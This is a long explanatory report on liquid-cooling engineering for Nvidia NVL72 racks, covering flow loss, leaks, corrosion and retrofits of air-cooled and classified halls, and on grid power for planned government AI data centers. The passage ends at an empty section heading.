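At 2.6 million gallons per megawatt each year, the 52-rack hall, with 7.5 megawatts of computers, would use nearly 20 million gallons of water a year, or about 53,000 a day. A secure site would have to store several days' worth to keep running when the town's water supply fails. Dry coolers could avoid most of this water use, but they would require a larger area of outdoor equipment and perhaps some chillers for heat waves.

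### When the flow stops

Loss of flow is the most urgent failure because a cold plate holds very little liquid. Nvidia's network switch holds 410 milliliters of coolant and receives 4.3 liters a minute, so fresh coolant replaces all of it in about six seconds.

*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses an energy balance to describe how fast a rack's temperature changes. The rate equals the heat from the chips, minus the heat lost to the room and the coolant, all divided by the rack's thermal mass (the energy needed to warm it by 1°C). If the flow stops, the coolant removes no heat and the room removes little, so the temperature rises at nearly the chips' heat output divided by the thermal mass.

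This allows a rough estimate for a single GPU, assuming that the cold plate and the coolant in it store as much heat as one kilogram of copper, 385 joules per degree Celsius. At 1,200 watts, the GPU would warm by about 3°C a second. If it started 20°C below the temperature at which it protects itself, it would begin to slow after about six seconds. If it then ran at half power and shut down after warming another 10°C, it would last about 13 seconds. The thermal mass and temperature margins are assumptions, but with other reasonable values the GPU would still shut down within seconds rather than minutes.

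This makes a power cut dangerous. The UPS keeps the chips running at full power, so if the pumps have no battery backup, the chips will overheat before the generators start. An operator can put the pumps on a UPS too, which costs little because the pumps use little power.

The outdoor equipment can stop for longer if the pumps keep running, because the chips first have to warm all the coolant in the loop. Eight GB200 racks put 920 kilowatts into their coolant. If their loop held 1,000 liters, the coolant would warm by about 0.23°C a second and take 65 seconds to go from 30°C to 45°C. A loop that already ran at 45°C would not have that time, so warm coolant saves electricity but leaves less time to respond to a fault.

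A tank of water in the building's loop can provide more time. It would need to hold about 6,700 liters to absorb the heat of the eight racks for five minutes while warming by 10°C. Five minutes could be enough for a chiller to restart after a power cut. A hall that depends only on dry coolers may need a smaller tank, because their fans can restart almost immediately.

Operators also have to avoid stopping the flow too suddenly. Moving liquid has momentum, so a valve that closes at once sends a pressure wave back along the pipe, an effect called water hammer. In a stiff pipe, stopping water that moves at one meter a second can raise the pressure by about 13 bar, above the 5 bar that Nvidia's switch can tolerate in a fault. Flexible hoses soften the wave, and *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* limits how quickly its controller may change the flow.

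### Leaks

Each rack has 27 trays with at least two couplings each, besides the joints inside the trays. Most leaks are probably slow drips at these couplings and joints. But the main hose carries one to three liters a second, so if it burst, it could put 10 to 30 liters on the floor in ten seconds. PG25 conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board. Deionized water conducts poorly at first but becomes more conductive as it picks up salts and metal from whatever it touches.

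Sensors can find a leak early, but the correct response depends on where it is. Arnold and Bowman (2025), in *Meta’s Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, described the responses in Meta's version of the rack:

| Where the sensors find liquid | Automatic response | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| At a cold plate or coupling | Report the leak | Replace the tray without an emergency stop |
| In the bottom of a tray | Switch to standby power and stop the liquid | Replace the tray, interrupting its work |
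| At the manifold or in the drip pan under it | Cut the main power and the liquid | Diagnose the rack or send it back |
| On the floor | Report the leak | Inspect by hand |

Meta shuts off the power and coolant together because chips running without coolant would overheat within seconds. It also lets operators adjust the responses. A sensitive setting protects the hardware but stops more work when a sensor gives a false alarm. Since all 72 GPUs often work on one model, a fault in a single tray can interrupt the whole rack.

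Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to at least 2 percent of those in use. For the 52-rack hall, that is 19 compute trays and 10 switch trays. A classified site may need more, since it cannot always return failed parts.

### Blockages and corrosion

Problems with the liquid itself develop more slowly. Small particles can block the narrow channels in a cold plate, and Nvidia specifies a filter of 25 to 50 micrometers, less than the width of most human hairs, for its switch. A blocked channel can overheat one GPU while the total flow through the rack looks normal, so operators have to monitor the temperature of each chip as well as the readings at the CDU.

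Lenovo's standards name four common causes of trouble:

- **Scaling.** Minerals come out of the water and form a hard layer, as in a kettle. The layer slows the transfer of heat.
- **Fouling.** Rust, fungi and other debris collect in filters and fine channels.
- **Corrosion.** The liquid eats away the metal. Small pits in a copper tube can turn into pinhole leaks in about two years.
- **Microbial growth.** Bacteria form deposits, which can block the flow and speed up corrosion.

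Some combinations of metals make corrosion worse. When copper and aluminum touch in the same water, they act like a weak battery and the aluminum dissolves. Even without contact, traces of copper in the water can settle on aluminum and corrode it. Lenovo bans aluminum from the loop for this reason. It also bans ordinary steel, and brass that contains lead or more than 15 percent zinc, but allows suitable grades of copper alloy and stainless steel. If a contractor installs even one valve made of the wrong metal, it could damage every rack on the loop.

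Dirt can also get in during construction. Lenovo ships its racks dry and filled with nitrogen to prevent corrosion and biological growth in transit. Vertiv's *Guidelines for Deployment of Single Phase Technology Cooling System* covers flushing, filling and testing the pipes. Crews have to do this work before they can connect the racks, so a schedule based only on rack delivery is incomplete.

Once the system is running, staff test the coolant for bacteria and measure its acidity, conductivity and level of protective chemicals. Lenovo calls for continuous monitoring of the chemistry in its best class of installation, monthly checks in the middle class and quarterly checks in the lowest.

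If the CDUs are inside a SCIF, outside technicians normally need an escort each time they take a sample or repair a pump. If the CDUs are in a room next door, technicians can work on them without entering the SCIF, but the coolant for every row has to be piped across the secure perimeter. A few large pipes can serve all the rows if they branch inside the hall.

### Spare pumps and CDUs

Nvidia (2025) recommends a building with no single point of failure, where staff can service any piece of equipment without shutting down the computers. For cooling, that means spare pumps and CDUs, valves to isolate each section of pipe, and more than one route for the water. Gigabyte's CDUs have two pumps, one of them a spare, and its larger model has two power feeds.

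A spare pump does not help if the CDU's heat exchanger clogs or its controls fail. At HPE's limit of eight racks per CDU, the 52-rack hall needs seven units. An eighth would cover the failure of any one unit, but only if shared pipes let it serve any rack. If each CDU has a separate loop, each needs its own spare and the hall needs 14 units. Shared pipes are cheaper, but they let contaminated coolant reach the whole hall.

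## 2025: fitting the racks into buildings designed for air cooling

Many of the halls where cloud companies wanted to put their first Grace Blackwell racks had no water pipes for cooling. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta therefore cooled the chips with liquid and released the heat into the room's air. This method, called liquid-to-air cooling, let them use their existing buildings but took extra floor space and electricity.

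### Why existing halls were a poor fit

A typical cloud rack draws 15 to 20 kilowatts, according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025). In many Microsoft and Meta buildings, fans pull in outdoor air, moisten it in hot weather, pass it through the racks and blow it out again. These buildings have no chillers or cooling towers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that AWS uses a similar design, because images of one of its Virginia campuses show no outdoor cooling units. Such buildings are cheap to run, but they have no cooling-water loop for CDUs that need one.

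In *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, Patel, Chu and Tseng (July 2024) predicted that most buyers would at first avoid the NVL72 and choose a version that split the 72 GPUs between two cabinets of about 66 kilowatts each, even though the pair would use about 10 kilowatts more than a single rack. The two-cabinet version would still need liquid cooling, but each cabinet would put less strain on the hall. AWS and Microsoft nevertheless found ways to cool the single-cabinet version.

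SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* reports that Meta demolished an unfinished data center because its old design supported too little power per rack, then started again with a new design.

### Amazon's In-Row Heat Exchanger

AWS began offering GB200 servers in July 2025. CRN's *AWS Unleashes New Nvidia Blackwell-Based Servers For Advanced AI Tasks* reported that they were the first liquid-cooled machines AWS had deployed at scale. AWS cools them with its own In-Row Heat Exchanger (IRHX).

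In TechRadar's *AWS is working on proprietary innovative cooling tech*, AWS vice president Dave Brown said the company did not buy an existing product because the alternatives would have taken up too much floor space, required major changes to the buildings or used much more water. He said some would have worked for smaller providers but could not supply enough cooling for AWS.

The IRHX has a pumping unit, a water-distribution cabinet and a set of fan coils. The pumps send liquid to cold plates that AWS designed with Nvidia. The warm liquid then flows through the fan coils, which stand in the row with the racks. Fans blow the heat into the hall, and the building's existing air system removes it. Because the coils are separate from the pumps, AWS can presumably add more coils to a row as its racks become more powerful.

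Brown said that with the IRHX, AWS does not need to design the data center around the rack. This is plausible for cooling, but the building still has to supply 132 kilowatts to each cabinet.

Amazon has also said that its engineers took four months to get from a whiteboard design to a prototype of its custom liquid cooling, apparently the same system, and another 11 to deliver the first production unit. Those 15 months included writing the control software and building a supply chain. Because AWS has already done that work, fitting out each later hall should be much faster. The company had planned for retrofits from the start. In Amazon's *AWS announces new data center components to support AI innovation* (2024), an executive said that the new designs were modular so that AWS could add liquid cooling to existing sites.

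AWS expects halls with the IRHX to use 9 percent less water than its air-cooled halls that use evaporative cooling. The saving is small because most of the heat still leaves through the same outdoor equipment.

### Microsoft's cabinets and the units on sale

Microsoft's heat exchanger unit (HXU) is a cabinet beside the rack that holds the pumps, coils and fans. Microsoft first used one for Maia 100, its own AI chip. In October 2024 it published its design approach, which it described as a way to use liquid-cooled chips in air-cooled data centers (Microsoft, 2024). A diagram from Microsoft (2025) shows two hoses between the rack and the HXU, one for hot liquid and one for cold. Neither the rack nor the HXU has to connect to the building's plumbing.

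When Microsoft showed its first GB200 rack that month, ServeTheHome noted that the cooler was twice as wide as the rack, although the rack held only eight of its 18 compute trays.

A year later, in *Next Generation HXU*, a Microsoft employee writing as andy_reg (2025) announced a model that could remove more than 240 kilowatts of heat, twice as much as the first in the same floor space. The first could therefore remove about 120 kilowatts, barely more than the 115 kilowatts that a GB200 rack puts into its coolant. The new model also has spare pumps and fans and a second power feed. Microsoft promises uptime above 99.9 percent, which still allows each cabinet up to nearly nine hours of downtime a year, during which the rack it cools can't run.

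Microsoft uses the same racks in buildings with and without cooling water. According to *Reimagining AI at scale* (Waqar, 2025), a GB300 rack connects directly to the building's water where it is available, and elsewhere a heat exchanger unit (HXU) releases about 136 kilowatts of heat into the room.

Other buyers can get similar equipment from manufacturers. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster* (2024) offered the rack with a 180- or 240-kilowatt liquid-to-air unit that needs no building water. The larger unit could cool two GB200 racks, whose coolant together carries 230 kilowatts of heat, with little capacity to spare. Supermicro also sells a 200-kilowatt unit, described in its *Liquid-to-Air (L2A) Sidecar CDU*.

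Some liquid-to-air products are not powerful enough for these racks. *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026) presents Google's version as a way to upgrade older halls one rack at a time, but the product handles only 60 kilowatts per rack.

| Equipment | Heat it can remove | Space it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's first HXU | About 120 kilowatts, inferred | Twice the width of the rack |
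| Microsoft's second HXU | More than 240 kilowatts | Twice the width of the rack |
| Supermicro's sidecar | 200 kilowatts | 1.1 meters wide, 1.4 meters deep |
| Google's Brazos | 60 kilowatts | Three modules in a neighboring cabinet |
| Meta's cooling cabinets | Enough for 72 GPUs in two racks | Four cabinets |

### Floor space, fan power and room air

Supermicro's sidecar covers about 1.56 square meters, more than twice the area of the NVL72 rack it cools. Meta's arrangement is larger. Arnold and Bowman report that in Meta's air-cooled buildings, 72 GPUs occupy two racks of up to 93.5 kilowatts each, with two cooling cabinets on either side. Lockwood calls this a reminder of what happens when a company saves money on its buildings and then tries to fit supercomputers into them.

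The criticism is fair, but power would still usually run out before floor space. In the 52-rack hall described earlier, even six positions for each group of 72 GPUs, plus the supporting racks, would fill only 364 of the 750 available positions. Floor space matters more in a small SCIF, where every additional square meter needs accredited walls around it.

The fans use more power. The sidecar draws up to 19 kilowatts, all of which also becomes heat in the room. In the same hall, adding 19 kilowatts to the 144 already needed for each rack and its supporting gear would cut the number of racks from 52 to 46.

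The loss should be smaller in practice because a GB200 rack needs little more than half of the sidecar's capacity. The fans could run more slowly and might use only about 4 kilowatts, which would allow 50 racks.

Liquid-to-air cooling also does not increase the amount of heat the building can remove. With the sidecar at full power, one GB200 NVL72 rack puts 151 kilowatts into the room, as much as 15 ordinary 10-kilowatt racks. A hall with enough air cooling for 100 of those ordinary racks could therefore support at most six NVL72 racks, and the operator would have to spread them out or direct more air to them.

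Hot coolant helps a little because it can warm the air more as it passes through the coils. If the air warms by 20°C instead of 12°C, the fans need to move 4.8 cubic meters a second instead of 7.9 to remove the liquid's 115 kilowatts of heat. But the room's air conditioners must then be able to handle the hotter air.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called such systems inefficient "bridge" solutions and expected companies to buy more of them because too few buildings could supply water. Microsoft also seems to consider them temporary. *Flexible Cooling for AI Growth* (Bianchini, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) describes new data centers with zones for both liquid- and air-cooled machines.

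### Overheating, leaks and faulty connections

The first racks also had faults. In late 2024, Liu and Gardizy's *Nvidia Customers Worry About Snag With New AI Chip Servers* reported that Blackwell GPUs were overheating when Nvidia connected them in its custom racks. Unnamed employees, customers and suppliers said Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. In response, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the company was working with leading cloud providers, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia's Blackwell AI GPUs overheating, says report*.

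Analysts at SemiAnalysis thought the reports exaggerated the overheating problem. They told Business Insider that the design changes were minor and that Nvidia had already dealt with most of it, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell AI GPU overheating issues are seemingly overhyped* in Tom's Hardware. Both accounts could be accurate, since a small change to a cooling part can force several suppliers to rework what they have already built.

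But the problems did delay shipments. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Foxconn, Inventec, Dell and Wistron had overcome a series of technical problems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* summarized the article, which also mentioned leaks, software bugs and bad connections between chips. Nvidia's Taiwanese partners said shipments had begun at the end of the first quarter.

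Later deployments support the suppliers' claim that they had fixed the faults, though the suppliers had an interest in saying so. AWS opened its GB200 service that July, and by October Microsoft was scaling up to thousands of GB300 racks. The manufacturers had evidently solved the problems well enough for mass production. These deployments don't show how often racks leak or fail after installation, and Waqar gives no failure rate.

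An agency could reduce its risk by running each rack for a few weeks in an unclassified hall before moving it to a classified one. The rack would not yet have held classified data, so the manufacturer could still take back any part that leaked coolant.

### Retrofitting a classified hall

The current SCIF specifications date from 2021, three years before Nvidia announced the rack. Retrofitting a classified hall for it therefore relies partly on engineering inference from those rules and from commercial experience.

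Liquid-to-air cooling avoids running coolant pipes through the secure perimeter because its coolant never leaves the hall. With building water, even a group of eight GB200 racks needs a supply pipe and a return pipe through that perimeter. Each would be about 12 centimeters across if the water warms by 10°C and flows at two meters a second. The accrediting official would probably want to review the new openings.

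This advantage depends on the existing air system. A hall that recirculates its air suits the method well. A commercial building cooled with outdoor air is much harder to convert, because removing 7.5 megawatts of heat would take more than 100 square meters of openings in each direction, and nearly all of them would need protection.

Cooling equipment normally sends sensor readings over a network. Patel and colleagues note that CDUs usually share the management network that monitors the servers, and Waqar describes racks that send data for remote diagnosis. An air gap cuts that connection to outside vendors. A controller inside the rack can still detect leaks and high temperatures and shut parts down, but the vendor can no longer notice that a pump is starting to wear out by comparing the rack with thousands of others. The agency would need its own monitoring software and staff to interpret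 the results.

The government would probably also have to authorize the cooling equipment as part of the computer system. Supermicro lists SNMP v2c among the ways to monitor its sidecar. That protocol sends its passwords unencrypted, so a security assessor may want the operator to turn it off and use one of the alternatives. Even if the equipment were moved outside the perimeter, someone who could read the coolant's flow and temperatures could calculate how much power the racks were using, and so see when the agency was busy.

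Liquid-to-air cooling puts more machinery that needs maintenance inside the secure area. The 52-rack hall would need about 52 sidecars, each with its own pumps, fans and coolant, instead of the seven large CDUs that would be enough with building water. If every loop's coolant were tested quarterly, cleared or escorted technicians would have to do 208 tests a year instead of 28. Pumps and fans that staff can replace without stopping the rack are therefore especially useful.

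**Floor loading.** AleksandarK reports in *NVIDIA "Blackwell" NVL72 Servers Reportedly Require Redesign Amid Overheating Problems* that the rack weighs about 3,000 pounds, slightly less than HPE's figure of 1,500 kilograms for the GB300 version. At HPE's weight, the rack presses on its footprint with about 2,270 kilograms per square meter, or 375 kilograms per foot if it stands on four. The empty sidecar adds another 1,145 kilograms, though over a larger area. A concrete floor may well be strong enough, but a raised floor may need extra supports under the racks and along the route from the delivery door. Installing the supports means lifting the floor in a room where other classified machines are running.

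**Power.** Electricians would have to install new busways and breakers for the racks, and may need to switch off neighboring machines while making the connections. If the hall has radio shielding, its power-line filters could also limit the number of racks. Ten racks drawing 184 amperes each would use most of the capacity of filters rated for 2,000 amperes. Installing larger filters might require opening the shield and testing it again.

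### When to retrofit and when to build

A retrofit should be faster than new construction when an accredited hall already has spare electricity, spare air cooling and a strong enough floor. The operator can then add racks and liquid-to-air cabinets a few at a time. Padilla and Iyengar warn that changes to a whole building can take months, but even a slow retrofit could finish sooner than a new classified hall, which the estimates put at 14 to 26 months.

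A small retrofit can also be worthwhile. A classified hall with 500 kilowatts of spare power could run two NVL72 racks with sidecars, after an allowance for cooling and other building loads. Their 144 GPUs could hold 16 copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, which might serve many analysts. The hall could not train a large model or serve a whole agency, however good its cooling was.

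There is little reason to retrofit when the site's power supply is the limit. Liquid-to-air cooling uses more electricity than a water-fed system, so it makes a shortage slightly worse. The operator may be able to replace a panel or a UPS inside the building within months, but a new substation could take much longer. In 2006, the Baltimore utility estimated that one would take 18 to 30 months. An agency that has to wait that long can use the time to build a new hall with water pipes, or build somewhere with more power, as the NSA did in Utah.

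## 2025: plans for gigawatt-scale government AI capacity and its power supply

In July 2025 the Trump administration called for high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. That November, Amazon announced nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new computing capacity for government customers, 20 times the electrical power planned for computing at the NSA's Utah center. At this scale, getting electricity can take longer than constructing the buildings.

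### The AI Action Plan and the missing standard

The administration published its AI Action Plan, a long list of policy recommendations, on July 23, 2025. In one short item, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, it predicted that agencies would use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data. The data centers therefore had to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. The administration recommended two actions:

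- The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should create technical standards for high-security AI data centers.
- Agencies should make more use of classified computing that can run AI at scale.

The item has no budget, deadline or target in megawatts, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the plan as a whole does not bind federal agencies. The administration also proposed in the plan that the Defense Department negotiate priority access to commercial computing for use in a national emergency. Because classified systems are air-gapped, that access would help mainly with unclassified work.

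According to Lawfare, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts and make them a requirement in the relevant contracts. The NSA's AI Security Center must also write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

A year after the plan, NIST was still working out what its standard should cover. It held a workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026, announced in NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a standard from the research organization RAND, extra requirements from the SL5 Task Force, and a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

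Days later NIST released Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) as a draft for public comment. It covers computers, storage and software, and leaves the building, staff, supply chain and the systems that control power and cooling to separate work. NIST guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve the guidelines, so the draft changed nothing for a company designing a classified hall.

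### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion and break ground in 2026. The new capacity would go to AWS Top Secret, AWS Secret and AWS GovCloud data centers. GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified work, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Amazon did not say how it would divide the power among the three, and Dille, an editor at the trade publication MeriTalk, noted that it also gave no locations or detailed construction schedule.

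The plan includes Amazon's own Trainium AI chips as well as Nvidia hardware. Trainium can run many of the same models, but developers have to adapt software written for Nvidia GPUs. Amazon didn't say how the capacity would be split between the chips either, so the classified Nvidia capacity could be a small part of the 1.3 gigawatts or most of it.

The price suggests that the total includes the computers. Fifty billion dollars for 1.3 gigawatts is about $38 billion per gigawatt. In the same month, Amazon committed $15 billion to add 2.4 gigawatts in Indiana, or about $6 billion per gigawatt. The most likely reason for the sixfold difference is that the Indiana figure covers mainly land, buildings and electrical equipment.

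The full 1.3 gigawatts could power 10,000 NVL72 racks at 130 kilowatts each, or 720,000 GPUs, but no real data center could devote all its power to racks. The lower rows apply the allowances used earlier for the ten-megawatt hall: a 10 percent reserve, 144 kilowatts for each rack with its supporting equipment, and Epoch AI's factor of 1.2 for cooling and other building loads.

| Assumption | NVL72 racks | GPUs |
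|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the racks uses power | 10,000 | 720,000 |
| 1.3 gigawatts is IT power | about 8,100 | about 585,000 |
| 1.3 gigawatts is the total supply | about 6,800 | about 490,000 |

Amazon calls the figure "compute capacity", which sounds like IT power, but it does not define the term. If the last row is correct, half of the power goes to classified regions, and half of that goes to Nvidia racks, the intelligence agencies and the military would share about 1,700 racks with 122,000 GPUs. These fractions are invented, but the result is close to the 100,000 GPUs for classified work that Amazon and Nvidia announced in August 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*.

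In June 2026 Amazon was still citing the $50 billion expansion when it announced other programs for defense and intelligence customers, according to Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have confirmed a site, a permit or a construction start for the expansion.

In November 2026, Amazon broke ground on a $7 billion campus in Wheatfield, Indiana, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus* (2026). Butler (2026), in *Amazon AWS Breaks Ground On $7BN Data Center In Indiana*, also reports that the company spent more than $170 million on land in two Northern Virginia counties. But Wheatfield is part of the separate Indiana commitment, and Amazon has not publicly linked the campus or the Virginia land to the government plan.

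The lack of public information is weak evidence of delay. Amazon has good reason not to publicize the addresses of classified data centers, and a county permit for a data hall need not name the customer. Amazon could also build an ordinary campus and later set aside some halls for classified use, if it followed the SCIF rules for those halls from the start.

The Wheatfield design shows why that choice has to come early. Butler reports that the campus will mainly use air cooling and will need water only on hot days, about 2 percent of the year, or roughly a week. If the air cooling works by blowing outdoor air through the halls, they would be hard to convert to classified work later.

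### How a large site gets connected to the grid

Electricity for a campus of several hundred megawatts has to come from high-voltage transmission lines. A 300-megawatt campus supplied at 35,000 volts would draw about 5,000 amperes in each of the three conductors. At 230,000 volts, a common transmission voltage, it would draw about 750. Getting such a connection usually involves these steps:

1. The developer asks the utility for a number of megawatts by a certain date. Engineers model the grid at its busiest hours, and check that it would still work if a line or a large transformer failed.
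2. The two sides sign contracts, usually in stages. These protect the utility from paying for equipment that the customer then decides not to use.
3. The utility or the developer builds a substation at the site. Large transformers and circuit breakers can take years to arrive.
4. The utility strengthens the transmission lines if the study found them too weak. New lines need land and permits.
5. The developer installs backup generators and tests them with the site's own equipment.

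Much of this can overlap with constructing the halls, but a hall without a working substation can't run its racks.

Several intelligence agencies have their headquarters in Northern Virginia, which also has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Dominion Energy, the main utility there, used to take three to four years to connect a large customer. In 2024 it said connections would take one to three years longer (Axios, 2024). According to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Power Hookups in Virginia*, the longer wait applied only to data centers that needed more than 100 megawatts and that Dominion had not already evaluated.

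A site just under that threshold could still run about 520 NVL72 racks, with more than 37,000 GPUs. An agency might therefore have gotten capacity sooner from several medium-sized sites than from one large one, unless the utility studied the sites together.

The queue has since grown. In February 2026 Dominion reported requests for 70 gigawatts, nearly three times its record demand, according to JoJack (2026) in Virginia Business. That October it had 54.9 gigawatts of data centers at some stage of contracting, according to *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026). Only a little over 12 gigawatts of that had reached an electric service agreement, the contract under which Dominion supplies the power. Many of the other projects may never be built, because developers sometimes apply in several places for the same data center.

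Dominion handles this uncertainty by studying projects in batches and limiting the power in each batch, which it says avoids spending on lines for customers who never come. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group quoted by News From The States, objects that well-funded projects have to wait alongside speculative ones and that the queue can take up to 15 years to clear. The coalition wants the rules changed, so its figure is probably a worst case.

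Local politics can also delay grid equipment. Dominion wants to replace a 230,000-volt switching station at Vint Hill, in Prince William County, with a larger one that can connect to 500,000-volt lines. It expects the area's grid to fall short of reliability standards as early as 2027, largely because of data centers, and has warned that rejecting the project could lead to brownouts. County staff recommended approval, but in June 2026 the supervisors put off their decision for 90 days after residents objected, as Potomac Local's *Prince William Supervisors Defer Vint Hill Switching Station Decision Amid Resident Concerns* (2026) reported. Some homes are about 340 feet from the site.

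Neighboring Loudoun County, whose data centers already use at least 3 gigawatts, voted on November 17, 2026 to pause decisions on many new ones. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* puts the pause at 10 months. Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026) puts it at up to 12 months and reports that it covers substations and could affect 33 applications. The county can make exceptions for projects that keep the grid reliable, and properties in one established business district are exempt.

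Federal policy has little effect on these delays. The administration issued an executive order on the day it released the Action Plan to speed up federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). But counties control their own zoning, and faster federal permits do not shorten the wait for transformers.

### Building where there is spare power

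Classified AI can run far from the people who use it. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a question sent 1,000 kilometers arrives in about five milliseconds, while a model takes seconds to write a reply. The agencies would need an isolated, encrypted link between the sites, but AWS already runs two Top Secret regions more than 1,000 miles apart.

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the best evidence of how much spare grid capacity can speed up a data center project. Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers* reports that construction began in the spring of 2024. The first buildings were running 18 months later with about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and the campus passed one gigawatt six months after that. Amazon did not need new power plants or high-voltage lines because the local grid had capacity left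 over from the coal era.

Two years for a gigawatt is much faster than seven years for a connection in Virginia, so 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity is feasible before the end of the decade at the right sites. However, the New Carlisle buildings did not have to meet SCIF rules, and Cleanview reports that Amazon is having more trouble finding sites with so much unused capacity.

Where the grid has no spare power, data centers need new power plants. Cleanview counts 17.5 gigawatts of planned gas generation linked to Amazon's data centers, including a 7.65-gigawatt plant in West Texas. Developers expect the first turbines at another new plant, the 4.5-gigawatt Homer City plant in Pennsylvania, to start producing power in 2027.

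A data center that depends entirely on its own power plant needs more generating capacity than it uses. Homer City will have seven turbines of roughly 640 megawatts each. If a 1.3-gigawatt site had two turbines of that size, it would lose half its power whenever one stopped. A third would let it run at full power after one failure, but would bring its capacity to about 1.9 gigawatts. Smaller turbines need less spare capacity, because fourteen 100-megawatt units would still supply 1.3 gigawatts after one failure, but they usually burn more fuel for the same electricity.

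One reason to combine turbines with a grid connection is that the connection can replace the spare turbines. It also helps steady the rapid power swings of AI training.

Diesel is practical only for emergencies. A diesel generator produces about 14 kilowatt-hours from a gallon of fuel, so running 1.3 gigawatts would burn about 2.2 million gallons a day, or nearly 250 tanker trucks. Amazon would spread this load over several sites, but the operators of each secure site would still have to decide how many days of fuel to store and which machines to shut down first.

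### Federal and military land

The administration also recommended in the Action Plan that agencies make federal land available for data centers and their power plants. The Energy Department had already identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, and chose four of them to open to private developers. One is the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, part of the nuclear weapons complex. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced in the Department of Energy's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* that the contractor Amentum would develop a one-gigawatt data center there. It would have about two gigawatts of its own generation, from natural gas at first and nuclear reactors later. Some of the extra power may go to the public grid, since one stated aim is to increase the grid's supply.

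Such federal land has advantages for classified work because the sites already have fences and guards, which could count as security in depth, and are often exempt from local zoning. But the amount of generation planned for Savannah River suggests that the existing power supply there could not meet a gigawatt of new demand.

Members of Congress have been more cautious about data centers on military bases. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that plans for these data centers account for their energy needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee added language to its fiscal 2027 defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases (Picon, *Appropriators weigh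 in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026). The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27, but because the vote covered the whole $1.07 trillion bill, we can infer little from it about how many members objected to the data centers.

Neither measure bans data centers on bases, and the concern about energy is reasonable. The NSA's campus at Fort Meade drew 65 to 75 megawatts in 2007, when it was running short of power. A one-gigawatt data center on the same grid would use about 14 times as much, so a base would need a firm agreement about who loses power first.

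### Los Alamos and the government-owned alternative

An agency can also buy a supercomputer and put it in a building the government already owns. Los Alamos did this with Venado, where it installed OpenAI's models. Of Venado's 3,480 superchips, 2,560 are Grace Hoppers, each with one GPU. The other 920 have only CPUs.

HPE built Venado from fanless cabinets that cool all their computing hardware with liquid, which avoids the 17 kilowatts of heat that an NVL72 rack releases into the room. The laboratory already ran Crossroads, another liquid-cooled HPE supercomputer, so its staff had experience with pipes, pumps and coolant.

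| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Nvidia announces that Los Alamos will get a supercomputer with Grace processors in 2023 |
| April 2024 | Los Alamos unveils Venado |
| January 2025 | OpenAI announces an agreement to install its models there |
| May 2025 | The weights of o3 arrive |
| August 2025 | Venado is on a classified network and running o3 |

The last step was quick, but the whole process took more than four years. An intelligence agency that ordered hardware today would also have to go through the earlier steps.

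Venado is also small beside Amazon's plan. It drew about 1.7 megawatts in the benchmark run that placed it on the Top500 list of supercomputers, so the plan's 1.3 gigawatts would power nearly 800 machines like it. In NVL72 racks, 1.7 megawatts would run 12 or 13, not counting cooling and supporting equipment. A machine of this size can give thousands of cleared staff access to a model, but several agencies running many automated AI agents could soon use all its capacity.

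An agency that owns the machine controls who uses it and when, without paying a cloud company to keep spare GPUs ready. But the agency is then responsible for replacing the hardware and would need its own approvals for the building and the computers. Other work may also suffer, as the unclassified research on Venado did.

Los Alamos is therefore a useful model mainly for agencies that already have a liquid-cooled supercomputer, or at least a secure hall with spare power and water pipes. The NSA's computing center at Fort Meade is an obvious candidate, since the agency planned it for 60 megawatts and some liquid-cooled machines. In principle, that much power could run about 400 NVL72 racks and their supporting equipment, but the NSA does not publish how much of it is already in use.

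## May 2026: the shortage on classified networks and the $9 billion request

By May 2026 the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that work on classified networks were struggling to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT. The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, blamed a shortage of Nvidia's superchips, which the $9 billion request was meant to relieve. It also described a shortage of buildings, which affects how much the money can achieve and how soon.

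### What the Times reported

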